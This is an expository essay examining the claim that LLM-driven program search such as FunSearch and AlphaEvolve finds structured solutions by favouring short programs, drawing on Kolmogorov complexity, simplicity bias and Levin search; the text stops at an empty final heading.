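# Does searching for short programs yield structured solutions? Description length in program search

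## The claim and the ideas behind it

Program search is a way of finding a mathematical object or an algorithm by generating, running and scoring computer programs that produce it, rather than searching over the objects themselves. One example is the cap set problem in combinatorics, where the goal is to find the largest cap set for each n. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. For n = 2, the largest has four vectors, for instance (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). A search over objects stores a list like this, adds or removes a vector, and keeps the change if the list has grown without breaking the rule. A program search instead edits code that prints the list.

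Program search has produced record mathematical results. FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), found a cap set of 512 vectors for n = 8, where the best known had 496. In recent systems a large language model writes each edit to the code, and one call to such a model takes vastly more computation than adding a vector to a list. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) estimates that program search often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search. FunSearch's developers explain its success partly by program length. They argue that good solutions have short programs and that a search over programs tends to find short ones.

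### The FunSearch loop

A user of FunSearch supplies an evaluator and a skeleton, two pieces of code that stay fixed during the search. The evaluator runs a candidate program and scores its output. For cap sets, the score is the number of vectors, and a set that breaks the rule gets no score. The skeleton is the hand-written part of the program. For cap sets, it is a greedy procedure that uses a priority function to compute a number for each of the 3ⁿ possible vectors. It then sorts the vectors from highest number to lowest and goes through them in order, adding each one that does not complete a forbidden triple. The search changes only the priority function, which starts as a single line that returns 0 for every vector.

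Each round starts from the population, a store of programs that ran correctly, with their scores. FunSearch draws two priority functions from it, favouring high scores and short text. It places them in a prompt in ascending order of score, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, followed by the header of an unwritten `priority_v2`. The language model writes the body of the new function, and the evaluator runs it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a code model built on Google's PaLM 2, without training it further on their problems. FunSearch discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output, and adds the rest to the population. It divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately to keep the programs varied. Periodically, it clears the worse half of the islands and reseeds each with a good program from a surviving island. The published results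 used on the order of a million samples from the model.

The priority function need not list any vectors, because it determines the list together with the skeleton and the value of n. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code. Candidates for the same n share the same skeleton, so their description lengths differ only because of their priority functions.

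FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve, its successor from Google DeepMind, runs a similar loop on whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Other groups have since built similar open-source systems. When Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four such systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, they still treated what these agents evolve as an open question.

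### The hypothesis in 2023 and in 2025

In their paper's discussion, Romera-Paredes and colleagues offered a hypothesis for why FunSearch can handle much larger instances of structured problems than traditional searches can. They argued that it does so because it "implicitly encourages concise programs". Most problems people care about are structured, they reasoned, so a computer program describes the solutions more concisely than other representations do. For example, a program of a few lines generates an admissible set of more than 200,000 vectors, which is used to build large cap sets in high dimensions. In a loose sense, they added, FunSearch looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

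The researchers hedged the claim less when they presented it outside the paper. In the accompanying announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) stated without qualification that the system favours solutions represented by "highly compact programs", and that this makes its output easier for researchers to understand. In a conference lecture, also titled *FunSearch*, the paper's first author, Romera-Paredes (2024), still called the claim "our hypothesis" but dropped the qualifier "loose sense", saying that by searching over programs, "we are implicitly looking for objects with small KC" (Kolmogorov complexity).

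Symmetric solutions are rare, yet FunSearch tended to produce them. The paper attributes this both to symmetric solutions taking less information to specify and to language models trained on human code tending to write code that resembles it. These causes are hard to distinguish by looking at the output, because a model trained mostly on tidy programs would write loops and symmetric conditions even if the search ignored length.

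The general idea is older than language models. The title of Schmidhuber (1995), *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, already links low complexity to generalization. The abstract of a 1997 article, *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, states that the simpler the network that explains the training data, the better it should do on test data.

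In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) split the claim by type of problem. They hypothesised that highly symmetric solutions call for programs that construct the object directly, since these tend to be more concise, while solutions without symmetry call for programs that themselves search for the object.

Georgiev and colleagues then gave a fuller argument, about a graph. The task is to join 50 points by as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be described in short, elegant code. A search that adds and removes edges will usually get stuck first at a local optimum, meaning a graph that no small change improves. There are countless such graphs, which Georgiev and colleagues call "ugly", and they might not correspond to any simple program. If so, a search over programs would skip them. They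 write that program space "might act as a powerful prior for simplicity and structure", and add that even a unique best graph can have many natural programs, so the search can succeed by finding any one of them.

This version goes further than the 2023 one. A preference for short programs is useful only if it removes more bad candidates than good ones. It isn't enough that good objects have short programs, because mediocre objects might have them too, and the search would then find mediocre objects faster. The remark about ugly graphs adds this second condition, though it is hedged with two uses of "might".

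They also concede that the best solutions to some problems have no simple description, even as a program, and report that AlphaEvolve does very well on those problems too. Their standard setting for finding constructions was search mode, in which each evolved program searches for a construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. A record set in that mode is weak evidence for a simplicity prior, since a program that tests millions of candidates may succeed because of the testing.

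### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently in the 1960s at the measure that the hypothesis invokes. Fix a universal programming language, one in which a person can write any computation at all. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : p outputs x }

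Romera-Paredes illustrated the idea in his lecture with two strings, `abababababababab` and `kasjiovmoisoeimpsl`. In Python, `print("ab"*8)` produces the first and is 13 characters long. The obvious program for the second quotes the whole string and is 27 characters long. The gap widens quickly for longer strings. `print("ab"*1000000)` has only 19 characters but prints two million. When "ab" is repeated n times, only the digits of n make the program longer, so the string's complexity K grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A program that quotes a patternless string grows as fast as the string does. Any string can be quoted, so no string has a complexity much above its own length.

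A string can have low complexity even if it has no visible pattern. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the digits of π look random, but a short program can produce them forever. Measured by K, the first million digits of π are about as simple as a million ones.

The definition seems to depend on the choice of language. By the invariance theorem it does so only up to a constant. For any two universal languages there is a number c, the same for all strings, such that

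|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a compiler for the second language, written in the first. Appending the shortest program for x in the second language to this compiler gives a program in the first language that prints x. This program is longer than the one appended by the compiler's length, c, which does not depend on x, so K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c. Exchanging the languages gives the other inequality.

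The constant c becomes negligible for long strings, but it can dominate for short ones, and *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes that in practice c can be arbitrarily large. For any string, patternless or not, one can design a language in which the one-bit program 0 prints that string, while a 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The language is universal, and the chosen string has a complexity of one bit in it. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard a statement about the complexity of one particular string as not very meaningful; the theory concerns how K grows. In program search, a full Python interpreter is far longer than any 20-line priority function, so the theorem cannot establish which of two priority functions is simpler in some absolute sense. Lengths have to be compared within one language, with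 its built-in functions and libraries, and the results depend on what that language can express briefly.

Another drawback of K is that no program can compute it. The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which Bédard (2025) states in terms of syllables in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" is itself a description of fewer than twenty syllables. Replacing English descriptions with programs turns the paradox into a proof. Suppose a program could return K(x) for every string x. A larger program could use it as a subroutine in a loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first whose complexity is at least 2,000,000 bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many shorter programs. Suppose the subroutine and the loop take 1,000,000 bits together. Writing down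 the number 2,000,000 takes 21 more, plus a few to mark where it ends. The larger program would then be barely more than a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can return K(x) for every x.

Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one prints x is not a reliable way to find K(x), because some programs never halt and no general method can tell these from slow ones. K(x) can therefore only be approximated from above. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound, and so does a compressor such as gzip, but no general procedure can certify that a program is the shortest, as Silva (2026) puts it in *The program is still there*.

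The two halves of the hypothesis therefore need different kinds of argument. We can show that a good solution has low complexity by exhibiting a short program for it, as FunSearch does. But no general method can confirm that a particular ugly graph has no short program, so an argument about ugly graphs has to be a counting argument over all graphs.

### Four links

The hypothesis strings together four claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

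1. The search prefers short programs. Among candidates of equal score it reaches those with short descriptions more often than the rest, a tendency called compression bias. Whether a given system has it is a question about its code and settings, and the word "implicitly" in the 2023 paper leaves open where the bias comes from.
2. Short programs give regular objects. This link is mathematical, and π is already a warning about what "regular" can mean here.
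3. Good solutions are regular. No theorem about K supplies this one; it is a claim about the problems people choose to work on.
4. Regular solutions work on new cases, that is, on sizes or data that the evaluator did not use during the search. Success there is what the word generalisation refers to.

FunSearch's starting point shows that a very regular solution is not always a good one. Its initial priority function returns 0 for every vector. If the vectors are in dictionary order, the greedy skeleton then collects exactly those without a zero entry. These form a valid cap set, because three entries drawn from 1 and 2 add up to a multiple of 3 only when all three are equal. It would be hard to find a shorter priority function or a more regular set, but for n = 8 the set has 256 vectors, half as many as the one FunSearch eventually found.

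How much generalisation matters depends on what the user wants. A mathematician who wants one large cap set in eight dimensions doesn't need it, because the evaluator has already checked the set. In online bin packing, where a program must assign each item to a bin as it arrives and use as few bins as possible, a heuristic that works only on the items it was scored on is useless. For users who need a program that generalises, AlphaEvolve has a generalizer mode, which scores one program on many problem sizes. The theoretical argument that short programs should do well on new cases rests mostly on minimum description length, the rule of choosing the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model.

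The language model's tendencies complicate the first link in particular. If models write regular code because people do, a search could find regular and general solutions even if nothing in it favored short programs. The results would look like those of a search that did favor them, but program length would not explain the regularity.

### Short, regular, general, readable

Discussions of these systems tend to use "short", "regular", "general" and "readable" together, although the words describe different things. Fawzi and Romera Paredes, for example, move from "compact" to easy to comprehend within a few lines. "Short" describes a program's text, and "regular" describes the object the program prints. "General" refers to performance on cases outside the scoring, and "readable" refers to how easily a person can follow the program.

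Shortness, regularity, generality and readability can each occur without the others. A one-line program that seeds a random number generator and prints a thousand bits is short, but the bits show no visible pattern, don't solve any other case, and can't be predicted by reading the line. A highly symmetric cap set listed vector by vector is regular, but the list is long, covers only one dimension and is hard to read. A neural network with millions of weights may classify photographs it has never processed before, which makes it general, but it isn't short, regular or readable. A printed telephone directory is readable, but it is long, has no pattern and doesn't give the number of anyone it leaves out.

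The FunSearch paper describes the same 512-vector cap set in two ways, and the shorter description is harder to understand. The first is the evolved priority function, a few dozen lines of arithmetic that multiply a score by 1.5 or 0.5 when certain entries match. It is nearly impossible to tell from this code which vectors will end up in the set. The second is an explicit construction that Romera-Paredes and colleagues worked out by hand. It sorts the vectors into four groups of 128 by how many entries are non-zero, where the zeros fall, and how many "reflections" a vector has, meaning positions where an entry equals its mirror image counted from the other end. The construction is longer because it spells out tables of permitted positions, but it is much clearer. The evolved code already contained the reflections, as comparisons between mirrored entries. Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician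 who collaborated on the project, called the idea of classifying vectors by reflections novel, in a comment that Romera-Paredes quoted in his lecture.

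## Why a short program usually produces a regular object

There are far fewer short programs than long objects, so only a small share of long objects can have a short program, and those that do must be unusual in some way. This count is exact and takes a few lines. It is harder to work out what "unusual" means, and whether it means the symmetry that FunSearch's developers noticed in their results.

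### Counting short programs

Any finite object can be written as a string of bits. A graph on 50 points, for example, becomes a table of 1,225 bits, one for each pair of points, with 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge. There are 2^n strings of length n. Now fix a language and count the programs shorter than n − c bits. There is at most one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so the total is at most

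1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c) strings can have a program shorter than n − c bits. That is less than one n-bit string in 2^c. For c = 20, fewer than one string in a million has a program that shortens it by more than 20 bits. This bound holds in every language, with no unknown constant. Equivalently, as *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states, at least half of all strings of a given length can't be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three quarters can't be shortened by more than two.

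A short program is therefore evidence about where an object came from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of bits saved as a test statistic. Suppose someone claims to have made a graph by tossing a coin for each of the 1,225 pairs, but the graph has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table. Coin tosses would produce such a graph less than once in a million attempts.

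The test works only if we choose the language before looking at the graph. Two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount in the complexity they assign to a given string, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction*. A FunSearch user chooses Python before the search begins but writes the skeleton with the problem in mind, so a priority function can be short partly because the user put knowledge into the skeleton.

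The count also applies to the "ugly" graphs of Georgiev and colleagues, the local optima that they suspected might have no simple program. In any collection of objects, fewer than 2^k can have a program shorter than k bits. This bound holds for the ugly graphs even though they are a small and peculiar subset, for which a statement about most graphs might fail. If there are more than 2^320 ugly graphs, fewer than one in a million of them has a program under 300 bits. The suspicion is therefore right about most ugly graphs if there are enough of them, but it may be wrong about the ones a program search would find.

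### Sampling programs instead of objects

Suppose a machine takes coin tosses as the bits of a program, stops reading once the program is complete, and runs it. The chance that it prints x is called the algorithmic probability of x. To make the end of a program recognisable, no program may be the beginning of another. Bédard gives 0, 10, 110 and 111 as an example of such a set. Random tosses begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 and 111 an eighth of the time each. In general, a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Marking the end costs little: with one of the codes in Bédard's notes, it adds 19 bits to a program of 1,000. Adding up all the programs that print x gives

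P(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

The shortest of these programs contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself, so P(x) can't be lower than that. (K here refers to programs that mark their own end.) The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, shows that P(x) can't be much higher either:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

The constant c depends on the language but not on x.

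The upper bound implies that random sampling cannot find an object often through long programs alone. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) summarises it, a string with many programs also has a short one. Suppose that 1,024 different programs of 50 bits all print x. Together they contribute 2^10 × 2^(−50) = 2^(−40) to the probability of x, as much as a single program of 40 bits. The theorem implies that x also has a program of about 40 bits, plus the constant. The proof gives probable outputs short codewords. If x has probability 2^(−40), it gets a codeword of about 40 bits, and a decoder, the same for every output, turns the codeword back into x. The decoder and the codeword together are a program for x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) adds that programs k bits longer than the shortest account for at most about 2^(−k) of the probability of x, up to a constant, so long programs contribute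 little once a short one exists.

Georgiev and colleagues suggested that a program search might find the best graph because the graph has short code and because many natural programs produce it. Under coin-toss sampling, these two reasons are nearly the same. The simplest source of extra programs is text that has no effect. Suppose all programs are 60 bits long, and the machine ignores the last 20 bits of any program that begins with a particular 40 bits. Then 2^20 different texts print the same object. A search that draws 60-bit texts at random, with no rule in favour of brevity, finds this object about a million times as often as an object that needs all 60 bits. This is one way a search could favour short programs "implicitly", as the FunSearch paper put it.

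Sampling objects directly does not favour regular ones. If we choose the edges of a 50-point graph by coin toss, every labelled graph has the same probability, 2^(−1225). If one of those graphs had a 300-bit program, a random program would print it with a probability of at least 2^(−300), which is 2^925 times higher. But 2^(−300) is still far too small to find the graph by blind sampling. FunSearch, for comparison, drew about a million programs, or 2^20. The coding theorem can explain why a search over programs leans towards regular objects, but the search also needs feedback from the evaluator and a much better source of programs than coin tosses, which the language model provides.

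### Simple outputs in input–output maps

The coding theorem concerns a universal machine and a quantity that no program can compute. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary computable maps, meaning any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs. They used the codeword argument again. Since every input to such a map gives an output, one can run them all, record the share P(x) that leads to each output x, and give x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits. A high-probability output therefore has a short description for anyone who already has the map. If the map is itself simple, the output is simple too. Dingle and his co-authors then replaced K(x) with an estimate, K̃(x), from a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. The result is an upper bound:

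P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. This tendency of random inputs to favour simple outputs is called simplicity bias.

The derivation assumes that the map is simple and nonlinear, that it has many possible outputs, and that it has many more inputs than outputs. It also assumes that the map does not produce a large share of pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. The researchers tested the bound on several systems, including these four:

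| Map | Input | Output | a | b | Outputs that take up half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequence of 55 nucleotides | Which nucleotides bond | 0.32 | 3.2 | Under 0.1% |
| Model of a daily biological clock | 15 parameters | Rise or fall of a concentration over 50 steps | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Financial trading model | Random shocks | Price above or below equilibrium over 40 steps | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
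| L-systems, used to model plant growth | Growth rules of up to nine symbols | Branching shape | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

In all four systems, the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The researchers calculated the slope a from the number of possible outputs and the largest complexity, and needed the sampled probabilities only to set b. In the biological clock model, most sampled outputs lay within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures and deep neural networks among the other systems in which researchers have since observed simplicity bias.

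A fifth test shows why the map has to be simple. Dingle, Camargo and Louis filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by a string of 32 input bits, and recorded whether each of the 32 results was negative. Half the inputs they sampled led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. The map therefore strongly favoured some outputs, but these were no simpler than the rest, because their patterns came from the matrix's 1,024 arbitrary entries. When they built the matrix from shifted copies of one simple row, the map did favour simpler outputs.

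In FunSearch, the map turns the text of a priority function into a set of vectors, and the skeleton is part of the map. A skeleton that is a greedy loop of a few lines adds little complexity to the map. A skeleton with a large table of arbitrary numbers would be more like the random matrix, and even a very short priority function could then produce a set with no structure.

A simple map doesn't guarantee the bias either. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) examines a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x by μx(1 − x) and converts the resulting sequence to bits. Simple sequences are clearly more common when μ is drawn from the whole range between 0 and 4, but all sequences are about equally likely when μ is fixed at 4, where the rule is chaotic.

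The nearest parallel to FunSearch's symmetric solutions comes from models of self-assembly, in which building blocks join into larger structures. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) reports that the distribution of symmetries in such models closely matches that of real protein complexes. Highly symmetric structures generally take less information to assemble, so evolutionary search finds them more easily, and natural selection need not be the only reason they are common. This directly supports the idea that a search can produce symmetry without rewarding it, though the programs here are assembly instructions, not Python.

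Under simplicity bias, a given simple output is more likely than a given complex one. But there are many more complex outputs, so together they can still make up most of a sample, as Dingle, Camargo and Louis point out.

### Simple outputs that rarely appear

The bound for computable maps has no lower half, so a simple output can also be very unlikely. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compare two ways for an RNA strand of 15 nucleotides to fold. In the usual notation, brackets mark bonded pairs and dots mark unbonded nucleotides:

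`((.(.(...).).))`

`.((.((...)).)).`

Both folds are symmetric and have an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits each. The second is about 560 times as likely as the first, because the first contains several isolated bonds, which are hard for RNA to form.

A counting argument shows that random inputs rarely produce outputs far below the bound. Suppose the inputs are n-bit strings and the probability of an output x is Δ bits below the bound, that is, 2^(−K(x) − Δ). Then 2^(n − K(x) − Δ) inputs lead to x. Each can be identified by x and its position in the list of those inputs, which takes K(x) + (n − K(x) − Δ) = n − Δ bits. Each of these inputs can therefore be compressed by Δ bits, which is true of few n-bit strings. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis conclude that all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, this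 limit is about one random input in 500, ignoring the constant factor.

There may still be many simple outputs that random inputs rarely produce. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found them in all four systems they examined and argued that researchers should expect them by default. They also tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. Picking the simpler output was right for 78% to 82% of pairs produced by random inputs and 63% to 80% of pairs drawn uniformly from the set of distinct outputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

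One example uses economic time series, with a 1 for each value above the series average and a 0 for each value below it. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s is about a thousand times as likely as a run of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although the compressor gives both the same complexity score. The first pattern is more likely because any steadily growing series produces it, while the second requires one very low value among high ones.

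Using a universal language like Python doesn't remove the problem. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that a computer that can run any Python program still produces the probabilities of RNA folding if it is only folding random RNA sequences. The same applies to a search that changes one function inside a fixed greedy procedure. A symmetric cap set might have a short Python program but be hard to reach by ranking vectors and adding them in order, in which case the search would rarely find it.

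### Short programs with no visible pattern

The theory is almost useless for small objects. The four-vector cap set for n = 2 is one of the 512 subsets of nine vectors, so a nine-bit table specifies it. In Python, `print()` alone takes seven characters, or 56 bits. Every Python program that prints the cap set is therefore longer than the table, so the counting bound doesn't apply. For n = 8, the table has 6,561 bits, so a program could be shorter.

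The constant c in the coding theorem causes a similar problem. If c is 100 bits, the theorem can't establish which of two objects is more likely when their complexities differ by less than 100 bits. Simplicity bias has nevertheless appeared in strings of only 40 or 50 bits. Dingle, Camargo and Louis call this perhaps surprising, since their derivation guarantees the bias only for large outputs. They found it much less clear in RNA strands of about ten nucleotides.

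A different difficulty with large objects is that some may have short programs and still look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. Finzi and colleagues give the standard cryptographic definition, which requires that no algorithm running in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers widely assume that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. If one turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a program consisting of the generator, the seed and a few bits to connect them, perhaps some thousands of bits in all. By the counting bound, only a vanishing fraction of million-bit strings have a program that short. Yet the string has no symmetry, gzip can't shorten it, and no practical statistical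 test would distinguish it from random bits.

The digits of π are an example that needs no unproved assumption about generators. If π is normal, as mathematicians suspect but haven't proved, every block of k digits appears with a long-run frequency of 10^(−k), as in random digits. *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi* (2016) reports that the frequencies of all blocks of up to three digits are consistent with this. By the end of 2025, 314 trillion digits were known, and *Can π generate itself?* (2026) uses them as a source of random points for estimating π.

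Low complexity therefore doesn't imply symmetry, or any pattern that a reader or a statistical test would notice. This is why the 2018 bound needs its assumption about pseudorandom outputs. A compressor would rate such outputs as complex even though they are simple. A map that often produced them would thus appear to violate simplicity bias, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes. The claim that short programs usually produce regular objects rests on observation. In the systems that researchers have tested, most simple outputs have patterns that a compressor can find, but no theorem guarantees this for Python programs.

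An object is regular in the sense of being compressible if it has a program much shorter than a plain listing of it, in a language fixed beforehand. Symmetric objects qualify if they are large enough. For example, a graph might have 50 points spaced evenly around a circle, with the distance between two points along the circle determining whether they are joined. There are 25 possible distances, so 25 bits and a short fixed program specify the whole graph, whereas a plain listing takes 1,225 bits, one for each pair of points. But a compressible object need not be symmetric, and the output of a pseudorandom generator is an example.

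A preference for short programs can't by itself keep ugly graphs out of a program search. A short program can seed a random number generator, add edges in random order wherever they create no triangle or four-cycle, and then try small changes until none of them helps. Each seed leads to a local optimum, typically an ugly one. With a 64-bit seed, up to 2^64 ugly graphs have programs that are only 64 bits longer than the code. If the code is L bits long, each seeded program has a chance of 2^(−L−64) under coin-toss sampling, and all the seeds together have a chance of 2^(−L). A program of L bits that directly constructs the best graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has the same chance, so random programs would print some ugly graph about as often as the best one.

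## Why running time has to be counted

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. As a result, the best solution to almost any optimisation problem has low complexity, whether or not it has any structure. Brute force can always find that solution, and brute force takes very little code. For cap sets, seven lines of Python are enough:

```
from itertools import *
def best(n):
    V = list(product(range(3), repeat=n))
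    for k in range(3**n, 0, -1):
        for S in combinations(V, k):
            if all(any(sum(t) % 3 for t in zip(*T)) for T in combinations(S, 3)):
                return S
```

The function goes through all sets of vectors, from the largest to the smallest, and returns the first one without a forbidden triple. For n = 2 it returns a set of four vectors at the 263rd attempt. For n = 8 it would return the largest cap set. Nobody knows what that set looks like, and it may have no symmetry. The set's complexity is still low, because these seven lines and the number 8 specify it.

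The argument works for any problem with a computable score and finitely many candidates of each size n. If c is the length of the brute-force code, then

K(first best object of size n) ≤ K(n) + c

and K(n) is only about as long as the number n written in binary, plus a little to mark where it ends. This is a case of a general rule, which *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives as K(output) ≤ K(input) + K(program) + O(1), where O(1) means a constant.

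Bad solutions can have low complexity for the same reason. A short program can also list every graph on 50 points that no single change improves and return the one with the fewest edges, which is the worst local optimum. Low K alone therefore doesn't distinguish structured optima from unstructured ones, or good graphs from mediocre ones.

### Levin complexity

Leonid Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

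Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂ t(p) : p outputs x after t(p) steps }

One extra bit of program therefore counts as much as doubling the running time. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026), a reposting of Levin's 1984 article, uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

Under Kt, brute force saves no bits compared with a plain listing. The 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors for n = 8 fall into groups of nine that agree in all but the last two entries. A cap set contains at most four vectors from each group, so it never contains more than half of all the vectors. The seven-line program must therefore reject all 2^6560 sets that contain more than half. Its running time alone adds at least 6,560 bits, while a table with one bit per vector has 6,561. In general, trying all 2^N objects that an N-bit table can describe takes at least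 2^N steps, which adds at least N bits.

A formula can do much better. Take the largest graph on 50 points without a triangle. Willem Mantel proved in 1907 that a triangle-free graph on n points has at most n²/4 edges, which is 625 here. One reaches this number by splitting the points into two halves and joining every point in one half to every point in the other. In Python:

`print([(i,j)for i in range(25)for j in range(25,50)])`

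At eight bits per character, the three obvious ways to produce this graph compare roughly as follows:

| Program | Length in bits | log₂ of running time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula above | 424 | 15 | 440 |
| A stored table of all 1,225 pairs | 1,300 | 15 | 1,300 |
| Brute force over all graphs | 1,600 | at least 1,225 | over 2,800 |

Here the formula is also the shortest program, so it ranks first under both K and Kt. The rankings would differ in a language where the brute-force program was 1,000 bits shorter than the formula. Brute force would then rank first under K, but the formula would still score about 200 bits lower under Kt.

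The gap between K and Kt can be as large as we like. One example is the first million-bit string that no program under a million bits prints within 2^2,000,000 steps. Such a string exists because there are more million-bit strings than programs under a million bits. A small program can find it by running all of those programs for that many steps and crossing off whatever they print, so K is tiny. But any program that prints the string has at least a million bits or runs for more than 2^2,000,000 steps, so Kt is at least a million.

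Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x verbatim and prints it gives an upper bound of B bits on Kt(x), and any better program must be shorter than B bits and stop within 2^B steps. There are finitely many programs that short, so one can run each of them for 2^B steps. This is impractical, since Levin's procedure for listing all objects at a given level of Kt takes time exponential in that level.

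The added term is small for programs that people can actually run, and matters a great deal only for programs too slow to run. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2^118 by now, so the added term would be about 118 bits, less than 15 characters of Python. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* makes the related theoretical point that the unknown constant in these inequalities is too coarse for anyone to observe the difference between K and Kt on the time scale of the universe.

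Counting running time rules out optima that only brute force can reach, but not the mediocre objects that a quick search finds. For example, a seeded program that improves a graph until it gets stuck might run for one second, or about 2^30 steps. Its running time adds only 30 bits, so the ugly local optima it finds have low Kt as well as low K.

### Levin search

Levin published a search procedure in 1973 whose running time explains why Kt uses a logarithm. The procedure looks for a program that solves a given problem, without any knowledge of what the program might be. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes, it needs a fast way to check answers, because an arbitrary program may print anything. In program search, the evaluator provides the check. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out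 a version that runs one program at a time:

1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Take every program whose length ℓ is at most log₂ t, shortest first. Run it for at most t × 2^(−ℓ) steps and check what it prints.
3. Stop if an answer is correct. Otherwise double t and return to step 2.

Suppose the only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. With a budget of 16, the program 0 gets eight steps, 10 gets four, and 110 and 111 get two each. If 110 solves the problem but needs four steps, including the check, it first gets them when the budget reaches 32. By then the search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 steps.

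In general, no program is the beginning of another, so the shares of the budget add up to at most one, and a round with budget t takes at most t steps. A program of length ℓ that needs t* steps, including the check, succeeds once the budget reaches 2^ℓ × t*. All the rounds up to that point take less than twice this budget, so the total is below

2^(ℓ+1) × t*

or at most double that if 2^ℓ × t* falls between two budgets. The logarithm of this cost is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, give or take a bit or two. Levin search therefore takes about 2^Kt(x) steps to find a program for x, provided that the check is quick.

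The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem instance, which makes the search optimal in theory, but the factor is enormous in practice. For the triangle-free graph, Levin search would need about 2^440 steps to reach the 53-character formula. That is far fewer than the 2^1225 or more that brute force over graphs would need, but no computer could perform either search.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to reduce the factor. As Chedid recounts, he suggested that a machine should keep its solutions to earlier problems and write new programs as short lists of references to them. Each bit this saves halves the search time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply the idea to language models, which can represent a probability distribution over programs. They conclude that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from training data equals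 the information the data share with the solution. With 30 shared bits, the search could be up to a billion times faster. They also argue that time pressure makes such learning necessary, because without a penalty for time, a system that can check its answers could solve every task by brute force without learning anything.

A measure of running time has to include fixed start-up time as well as growth with the size of the problem. Hutter describes an algorithm that goes through all proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program computes the desired function within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best time bound found so far. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, provided the bound is quick to compute. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that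 provably compute it. But the algorithm has a fixed start-up time of more than 2^ℓ steps, where ℓ is the length of the proof in bits. With a 1,000-bit proof, it would never get past this stage. A comparison of growth rates ignores the start-up time, where the brute-force search takes place, but Kt counts all of it.

### Time limits and search mode

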